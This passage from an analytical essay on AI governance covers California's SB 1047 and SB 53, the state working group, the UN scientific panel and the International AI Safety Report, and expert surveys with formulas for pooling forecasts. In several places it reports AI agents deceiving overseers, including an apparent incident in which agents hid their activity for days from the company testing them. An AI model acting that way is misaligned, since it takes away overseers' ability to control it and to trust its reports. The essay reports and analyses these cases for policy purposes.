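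Amendments over the summer also won some support. The June version of the bill would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, while the final version would have required "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard. Wiener also dropped a separate enforcement division. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) records that the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate gave its final approval the next day.

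### The veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom agreed in principle with much of what the bill's supporters wanted. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that consequences for bad actors must be enforceable. He added that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not, and he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve.

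Newsom shared the opponents' worry about innovation and adopted a version of Ng's complaint about what the bill targeted. His two main objections, however, conflict with each other. He faulted the bill for covering only the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, which is a reason to regulate more. He also faulted it for imposing strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, which is a reason to regulate less. Wiener complained about this inconsistency in a statement on the California State Senate website, and he rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

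The second objection also applies poorly to SB 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophes and tied its duties to the training and release of a model. Newsom wanted the law to depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Those criteria are sensible for regulating biased hiring tools, but a terrorist could get help with a pathogen from an ordinary chatbot that meets none of them.

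Newsom did not rule on the scientific dispute. His remark about small models is a capability claim, but he offered no evidence for it and wrote only that such models "may emerge". He called for a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", the kind of forecast on which the researchers disagreed. He mentioned neither liability for modified models nor open models, although twelve days earlier, at a Salesforce conference, he had expressed concern about a chilling effect on open-source developers. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found the message hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill would mainly have made companies that spend $100 million on a model publish and follow a safety protocol.

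### The working group

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he would work with Li and others on guardrails and a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley.

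The choice of Li was open to criticism because she had campaigned against the bill and her company, World Labs, had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that had also campaigned against it. None of the bill's three best-known scientific supporters joined the group, and all 23 contributors came from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie. But the 24 outside reviewers of the draft included Bengio and Lessig, as well as Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of predictions of imminent superintelligence.

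*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) relied on the International AI Safety Report for the state of the science and did not test any models or survey any experts. It also drew on histories of other technologies. In one, oil companies publicly stressed the uncertainty about global warming although their own scientists had modelled it fairly accurately. In another, the internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community and left security flaws that proved very hard to remove later. The report concluded from these cases that companies may know more about a danger than they admit and that the chance to act early can pass.

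The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and non-profit organisations. Some commenters objected to the comparison with tobacco and oil, because AI companies already publish safety documents voluntarily. Others disagreed about whether the amount of computing power used in training was a useful trigger for regulation. The final report summarises these criticisms and acknowledges that the group disagreed with many of them, which is more than most hearings provide. But it does not name the critics or include any votes or dissents by members, so readers cannot tell whether Li and her colleagues disagreed among themselves.

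The writers expressed more concern in the final version, of 17 June 2025, than in the draft. They added that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown even since March. They cited OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and a test on which the company's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

Some of the report's account of capabilities soon became outdated. It repeated the view of most experts that AI could not independently carry out long projects, such as several days of programming. By late 2026, models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the writers were right to take seriously the early laboratory evidence that models deceive their overseers, as the Hugging Face incident showed a year later.

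### Disagreement as a reason for disclosure

The group never produced the trajectory analysis Newsom had asked for. Instead, it reported that experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that there was partial evidence for all three. Some thought the worst risks were decades away, others that they could arrive within months.

Bommasani and colleagues argued that the state should respond to this uncertainty by making companies produce better evidence. The companies know most about their own models but publish little. On an index of 14 major developers, the average score for openness about measures to reduce risk was 31%. The group therefore favoured requiring developers to publish their safety practices and test results. Because companies can mislead, it also wanted outside researchers to be able to check their claims without risking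 a ban or a lawsuit. Employees who reported dangers would need legal protection even if no law had been broken. Once models were in use, developers would have to report harmful incidents, and users could do so voluntarily.

People who share LeCun's view can support such a programme because they expect its reports to show little to fear, and people who share Hinton's can support it because they expect an early warning. The reports would help more with claims about current systems than with forecasts, and they would come too late if the first unmistakable incident were irreversible.

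The group also reached agreement by leaving out the hardest questions. It made no recommendation on whether the state should forbid the release of dangerous models, require a means of shutting them down or hold developers liable for modified copies. Those provisions had caused much of the fight over SB 1047. The group could say that nobody had asked it to judge a bill, but a legislator could not learn from its report whether Li or Hinton had been right about SB 1047.

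### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in January 2025 with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. In July, after the group's report, Wiener added requirements for disclosure and incident reporting. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the two bills with the group's advice, using the enacted text of SB 53 from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

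| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Working group (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Use computing power only as a first filter; avoid generic tests of company size | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow a plan that meets a duty of reasonable care | Disclose safety practices | Publish and follow a plan; the company sets its own standards |
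| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable; ability to shut down | No recommendation | No ban or shutdown duty; publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Outside checks | Annual audit from 2026 | Third-party assessment is essential | No audit; disclose the role of any outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
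| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Wider coverage adds accountability and cost | Employees |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | No recommendation | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), which compared the two states' bills that July, put New York's fines at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers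 with more than $500 million in revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Illinois went further on outside checks with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

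### Common ground or political cover

California officials present SB 53 as the product of expert agreement. The law's findings cite the working group, and legislative staff described the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. Anthropic had been lukewarm about SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53, citing the group's principle of "trust but verify". Three trade associations still objected to the bill's penalties, reporting deadline and whistleblower rules that September, according to the California Legislature's analysis *SB 53* (2025).

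A less flattering account is that politics and industry pressure weakened the bill and the experts supplied respectable reasons. The late amendments support the first claim. In July the Assembly committee had added a requirement for independent audits from 2030, partly because the working group favoured outside assessment. The amendments of 5 September removed that requirement, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and made companies' assessments of risks from internal use confidential. The legislature's analysis lists these changes without citing any new evidence about AI.

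Legislators dropped audits even though the experts had called third-party assessment essential, so the experts can't have supplied the reasons for that decision. Legislators also overrode them on company size. The Assembly committee quoted the group's warning against relying on computing power alone, and responded by adding a revenue test of $100 million. But the group had also called generic tests based on the developer "generally undesirable", because a small company can build a dangerous model. The trade associations quoted that passage to the legislature, which had by then raised the test to $500 million. Both sides quoted the parts of the report that suited them, and industry lost the argument over the revenue test even though the experts' view supported its position.

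The political account explains more of the outcome. Newsom's veto had shown Wiener what would not become law before the working group began writing, and SB 53 contained no ban on release. New York had no panel like California's but also passed a disclosure law with a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, although its negotiators could copy SB 53. The working group's influence is clearest in the duties that remained, especially publishing risk assessments and reporting incidents. It is impossible to know whether Newsom would have signed those into law without a report he had commissioned himself.

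The Hugging Face incident shows how the late changes weakened the reporting requirement. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required companies to report a loss of control that caused injury or damaged property. The final law dropped property damage from that category. Companies now have to report a break-in that hurts nobody and causes less than $1 billion of damage only if a model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it did. The law also gives outside investigators such as METR no right of entry.

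## International scientific assessments: the IPCC model and its use for AI

California's working group took its account of the science from the International AI Safety Report, one of two international assessments of AI. The United Nations set up the other in 2025. Both draw heavily on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988 to tell governments what climate researchers know. IPCC authors review published studies rather than do new research, and they state how sure they are of each finding. They have done this long enough that others can check some of their projections against events.

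### How the IPCC reaches agreement

Governments first agree on an outline for each IPCC report. They and accredited organisations then nominate experts, and an elected bureau of scientists picks the authors. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) lists the bureau's criteria as expertise in the topic and a mix of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines. The bureau chose 234 authors for the 2021 volume on physical science.

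IPCC authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments together. They must answer every comment in writing, and review editors check the answers. The IPCC later publishes the comments and answers, including more than 78,000 comments for the 2021 volume. Even when the authors reject an objection, anyone can look it up and read their reason, whereas congressional hearings produce no comparable record.

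In the last, political step, the authors condense the report into a Summary for Policymakers, and government delegates go through it line by line until nobody objects. The authors attend and can veto wording that misstates the science, so governments can remove true statements more easily than they can insert false ones. For example, the draft 2014 summary on mitigation included charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Delegates cut the charts, though the material stayed in the full report. If delegates cannot agree, under IPCC rules they must explain their differing views and have them recorded on request. Differing scientific views should also appear in the report itself.

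Governments that have approved every line of an IPCC summary find it hard to dispute later. Bommasani notes that negotiators in the UN climate talks are not supposed to reopen its content, and he links the IPCC's reports closely to the Kyoto protocol and the Paris agreement. This approval process takes time. Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, puts an IPCC assessment cycle at six to seven years. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

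### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors use two scales to describe uncertainty. For confidence, they rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They then combine the two into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. For likelihood, each term has a fixed range of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
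| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

With such a table, readers of the Lords report would have known what "highly likely" meant. But definitions do not entirely solve the problem. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that members of the public took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%, even when they could consult the definitions.

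The scales can be applied to the claim that AI systems will do most AI research without human help by the end of 2028. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gathered some of the evidence in its July report. It found that AI agents outperformed human researchers on research-engineering tasks of up to two hours, but that their success rates fell on eight-hour tasks. The panel described these results as a lower bound because models had improved since the tests. It also cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. This evidence is probably "medium", because it is consistent but concerns tasks much shorter than a research project. Agreement is low, since Kokotajlo told senators that the chance was about 50%, while LeCun, who has given no figure, expects gradual progress.

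Medium evidence and low agreement give low confidence. Kokotajlo's estimate would count as "about as likely as not", but IPCC authors usually withhold a likelihood term when confidence is low. The sentence would therefore be "AI systems will do most AI research by the end of 2028 (low confidence)". Many legislators would take "low confidence" to mean that this probably won't happen, when it means only that experts lack a good basis for an estimate. The sentence would also omit Kokotajlo's number, which a later committee could have checked against what happened.

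### The missing ice sheets

In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Satellites had already shown some glaciers speeding up, but the models of the time could not reproduce this and the authors could not agree on how to quantify it. They disclosed the omission and added that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if ice flow increased in step with warming, and that they could not give an upper bound. A coastal planner who read only the headline range would still have prepared for 59 centimetres. Glaciologists were becoming more worried about rising seas, but the top of the range was lower than the 88 centimetres in the 2001 report, so the danger seemed to have shrunk.

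Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticized this practice in *The Limits of Consensus*, published in Science that year. They argued that seeking consensus draws authors towards results that models can quantify, because they can agree on those, and that policymakers therefore hear too little about extreme outcomes. They wanted the IPCC to give observations, theory and evidence from ancient climates as much weight as models, and to collect experts' estimates formally where models fell short.

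Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Oppenheimer offered a wider explanation in 2013. They argued that climate scientists were "erring on the side of least drama", leaning towards cautious estimates because they value restraint and fear a reputation for alarmism. Sea level data fit this fairly well. When Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Anny Cazenave checked IPCC projections in 2012, they found that temperatures had closely followed them, but the sea had risen by about 3.2 millimetres a year, against a best estimate of 2.0.

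IPCC authors have also overstated the effects of climate change. In their 2007 volume on impacts, they wrote without sound evidence that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the claim survived review although some reviewers had questioned it. After the scandal, the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, examined the IPCC's procedures and asked for a stronger role for review editors. Written replies to reviewers protect a minority view only if someone checks that the authors took the comments seriously.

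The 2021 report answered much of Oppenheimer's criticism. It gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions, and stated separately, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. It described how this might happen in a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", in which ice shelves break up early and the Antarctic ice behind them becomes unstable. Part of the support came from a formal elicitation of ice-sheet specialists. With a storyline, experts need to agree only that an outcome is possible and on what would cause it, which is easier than agreeing on its probability.

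AI assessments need something similar to the IPCC's storylines, because Bommasani sees the greatest disagreement among AI experts over extreme risks. A panel that reported only what everyone accepts would leave out Hinton's main concern. But a minister may remember a storyline's vivid account of a catastrophe and forget that it was labelled "low likelihood".

The IPCC's conclusions have withstood many political attacks, including a 2025 report for the US Energy Department. Even so, in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

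### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and the British government asked Bengio to chair it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The editors also issued two short updates in autumn 2025 because the field was moving too fast for an annual report.

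For the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated people to an advisory panel, which commented on the plan and the drafts. 96 experts contributed. The writers had full discretion over the content, and governments had no right to approve it line by line. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, had final responsibility for the text. A disclaimer states that the report does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government.

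The British government published the project's rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. Under these rules, writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, present the debate objectively and try to reach consensus. They can note dissenting views if differences persist. The rules on evidence are looser than in climate science. Bommasani reports that sources need not be peer reviewed, so the writers judge each source's originality, its impact and the openness of its methods. This lets them use recent work by AI companies, which often appears without peer review, but it makes the choice of writers more important.

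This arrangement is much faster than the IPCC's, and no government can delete an awkward finding. Governments can also ignore the result. The United States, one of the 30 countries that backed the 2025 edition, did not back the next one.

The two full editions describe three of the main disputes as follows:

| Dispute | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current systems cannot cause it. Some experts find it implausible in the next several years, some find it likely, and some see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. | Current systems still lack the abilities for it but show early signs of them. Opinion varies greatly because experts expect different things of future systems' abilities, behaviour and use. |
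| Pace of progress | Experts variously think that slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress is possible, even in the coming months and years. | By 2030 progress could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI speeds up AI research. |
| Jobs | Many people could lose their jobs, but many economists expect new jobs to make up for some or all of the losses. | Economists disagree about future effects. Overall employment shows no effect yet, but demand for early-career workers has weakened in some exposed occupations. |

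The 2025 wording on loss of control includes minority views but doesn't indicate how many researchers hold them. "Some" could mean a twentieth of researchers or nearly half, and a minister would want to know which. The later edition is more useful because it explains why the experts differ. An official who reads that progress might accelerate if AI speeds up AI research knows what to watch for. On jobs, the later edition replaces a mildly reassuring summary with a more balanced one and adds some early data.

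Neither edition uses defined scales like the IPCC's or attaches probabilities to these statements, so they are hard to score. Some statements about software are easier to check. The February 2026 edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that tasks of several days might be within reach by 2030 if trends continued. By late 2026, models were often finishing day-long tasks. "Often" is a weaker standard than "reliably", but the trend estimate now looks too slow, which is the direction of error Brysse and her colleagues would have predicted.

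### A chair who has taken sides

Bengio is a party to the dispute he is supposed to describe. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction, backed SB 1047 and joined the October 2026 call for a global body to contain dangerous models. He also co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. When the panel released its report in July 2026, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His statement is true, but LeCun would have chosen to emphasize a different fact.

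Anyone eminent enough to chair such a report has probably taken a position, and LeCun's critics would object just as strongly if he were chair. The contributors' views are more mixed than the chair's might suggest. The 2026 edition credits Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. The text on loss of control is also calmer than Bengio's speeches and includes the view that the danger is implausible.

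The objection still has some force because, even with a disclaimer, the person with final responsibility influences what the report covers and how much space each danger gets. LeCun is not credited in either full edition, whether or not he was invited. The InterAcademy Council recommended in 2010 that an IPCC chair serve for only one assessment, while Bengio has led every edition of the AI report. A sceptical co-chair with the right to publish a dissent would be a better safeguard than a disclaimer. Ressa, the UN panel's second chair, does not fill that role, since she said on the day of the release that the risks were too high.

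### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats. The Secretary-General proposed a list balanced by expertise, region and sex, with at most two members of any nationality. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Their work may not cover military AI. The UN does not review or approve their findings.

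The United States forced a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, objecting more to the UN's role than to the candidates' science. Ukraine's delegate objected to the Russian nominee's links to state institutions. The British delegate, who supported the panel, asked its members to agree on how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure.

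The founding resolution had left that question open. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague text and left the rules to the panel's chairs and vice-chairs. Developing countries had wanted some government guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative had suggested a compromise in its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, under which an advisory council could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and change its wording by a two-thirds majority. A longer version, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), defends the two-thirds rule, which departs from IPCC practice, by pointing out that the General Assembly decides its most important questions by the same majority. The footnotes were a good idea, but two-thirds votes on wording would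 have been risky because a political majority could have rewritten a finding without the scientists' consent.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. The report has no dissenting footnotes. The panel describes the contents as "a broad consensus among its members" and does not expect any member to endorse every point.

The panel reported widely differing views on AI's economic effects. Cautious forecasters expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, others expect it to raise economic output by 5% to 7%, and in one scenario of full automation output rises tenfold while labour's share of income falls from about 60% towards zero. The panel cited American evidence of a roughly 15% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. It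 concluded that research does not yet show how AI will affect the labour market. It also cited a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters in which most of the disagreement remained when respondents assumed the same pace of AI progress. If that is right, even an accurate forecast of AI capabilities in 2030 would leave an employment minister uncertain about the effect on jobs.

In its section on AI agents, the panel wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain autonomy and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. The section leaves out the researchers who think such a scenario implausible, although the International AI Safety Report had included them. The panel also wrote that progress "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating", which its data support. But it listed self-improving agents and an exponential acceleration of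 the technology as the long-term path without giving a date, a probability or any dissenting view. It gave LeCun's technical ideas more weight than his doubts about the danger, since it expects progress towards world models, the kind of system his company builds.

Within a week, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticized this smoothing in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, yet the report does not explain how members settled their differences. They also found it unclear why frontier AI and catastrophic risk received more attention than the harms of existing systems, and noted that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They asked for a published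 method, a stated threshold for consensus and calibrated language like the IPCC's. Their criticism is fair for loss of control but much less so for the economic chapter. Virginia Dignum, one of the five, had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea.

Consensus can also remove content from a definition. The panel broadly defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this wording, which other policymakers may copy, leaves out the people who design and train the machines.

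The panel's funding and its members' jobs also raise doubts about its independence. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues list the panel's funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and criticise it for not publishing the amounts or the members' declarations of interest. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing.

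That month, about two months after the Hugging Face incident, the panel released a brief on it. An IPCC-style process could not have worked so fast, though Oweke notes that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's "default interpretation" was that the incident reflected neglect of basic cybersecurity practices. This is close to LeCun's explanation. The panel considered a second possibility more serious, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The panel stated the disagreement more fairly here than it had in July.

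The UN panel's brief and the International AI Safety Report define "loss of control" differently. The panel uses the term for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Safety Report reserves it for cases with no clear way of regaining control. Agents that spent days hiding their activity from the company testing them arguably meet the first definition, but they do not meet the second because people stopped them.

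The two assessments also share contributors. Besides Bengio, UN panel members Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf are credited in the 2026 Safety Report. A government should therefore give agreement between the two bodies less weight than agreement between two separate groups.

Support for the UN's role has become more divided since the February vote. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that in November a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) identified the draft as Russian and described it as supporting the scientific panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The EU had welcomed the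 panel in February, so it may have objected more to this text or its sponsor than to the scientists. The panel could adopt rules on dissent before its next annual report, which it plans to publish for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the page for the *Preliminary Report*.

### Building consensus at a conference

Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on California's report, thinks that the Safety Report summarises evidence and records existing agreement, but that nobody brings AI researchers together to reach new agreement. He proposes giving that job to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He wrote this before the UN had formed its panel.

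Bommasani suggests three inexpensive trials. A standing group could work on disputed questions all year and present its conclusions at the conference. The organisers could invite papers that survey researchers' views or explain why studies conflict. They could also hold debates in the main programme and poll researchers before and after the conference. He would begin with two technical questions: which tests of AI models are trustworthy, and what measure should decide which models a law covers. An answer to the second would have helped California's legislators, who had to choose between computing power, training cost and company revenue while experts gave them conflicting advice.

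Bommasani argues that division among AI researchers is no reason not to try the IPCC model for AI, because climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC. He concedes that the division is immense, with some experts predicting that AI will entirely displace human labour by 2027 and others regarding it as an important but normal technology. He adds that opponents can still agree on useful measures, such as better ways of testing AI, and on how to reduce uncertainties they cannot yet resolve. For example, experts dispute how dangerous open models are but broadly accept that the right thing to measure is marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it.

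The comparison with climate science is the weakest of these replies. Climate researchers shared a body of physics and a growing temperature record, whereas AI forecasts concern systems that do not exist yet. The other two replies are stronger, but they shift the question from how capable AI will become to how to measure its capabilities. Agreement on tests would settle more disputes about current systems than about forecasts for 2030.

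Polls of conference participants might help policymakers sooner than consensus would. Committee chairs now invite witnesses without knowing how many experts hold each view. A NeurIPS poll that asked the same questions each year could provide that count, at least for machine-learning researchers. The AI industry funds much of the conference and employs many of its attendees, so the organisers would have to publish the answers of company and university researchers separately.

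## Surveys, structured elicitation and formulas for pooling opinions

The NeurIPS poll that Bommasani proposes has a precedent. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, surveyed authors from NeurIPS and other leading venues in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The method used to combine such answers into one number for a legislator can change that number more than tenfold.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

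*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the largest of these surveys. In October 2023 the team emailed people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, offering them $50 to take part. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The team gave randomly chosen groups different versions of some questions to test how much the wording affected their answers.

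One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated the same for every occupation, and their pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ so much. The people who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought obstacles to mind.

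Even the form of the answer affected when respondents expected the chance of machines doing every task to reach 50%. The estimate was 17 years away among those who named a year and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities for fixed years.

Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, since the wording stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. A policymaker could reasonably distrust both dates and still conclude that researchers had come to expect faster progress.

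The researchers also gave probabilities that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that, on one version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean. An advocate of strict rules can therefore accurately quote 16%, and an opponent can accurately quote 5%. A shift of a few percentage points in the sample would also have doubled the median, because 47% of respondents gave at least 10%.

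People who declined to answer may hold different views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear AI doom. Grace and colleagues had tried to keep people's views from affecting whether they took part by describing the survey only vaguely in their invitations. Only about 8% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so campaigners did not dominate the sample. But respondents who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher estimates of very bad outcomes. Thinking about the risks may have helped them see a real danger, or they may have thought about the risks more because they were already worried.

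### What newer surveys found

Later surveys asked different people different questions, which makes change hard to measure. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Concern has probably grown, as one would expect after the Hugging Face incident. But respondents in 2023 could not choose a complete stop, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

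By contrast, Karanam concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* in late 2025 that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers suggests they are not concerned about this threat. The surveys may conflict less than they seem to, because someone who rarely worries about extinction may still answer "5%" when a questionnaire requires a number.

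The best evidence of change in opinion comes from asking the same people the same question twice. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a project that does this. It collects monthly forecasts from experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, fewer than a quarter of them computer scientists. The others included economists, people from industry and policy institute staff.

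In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's members rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both increases were modest given the rapid progress in AI over those nine months.

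The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. The Institute defined AGI roughly as a system that outperforms leading professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The date isn't directly comparable with the AI Impacts survey's 2047, because the definitions differ and the experts gave their date on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

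The Forecasting Research Institute once misread its own pooled answers. In November 2025 it announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP's members would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose "rapid" would see almost no chance that a majority would. Readers objected in the comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the Institute corrected both the post and the report.

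### How the pooling rule decides the answer

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. If the camps are equally large, the simplest way to pool their views is to average the probabilities:

(0.001 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.1255, or about 12.6%

Another common rule uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The sceptics' odds are 0.001/0.999, or 0.001001, and the concerned group's are 0.25/0.75, or 0.3333. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

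√(0.001001 × 0.3333) = 0.0183

These odds correspond to a probability of 0.0183/1.0183, or about 1.8%. A legislator who would support a costly licensing scheme only for risks above 5% would vote for it under the first rule and against it under the second, with the same information about AI in both cases.

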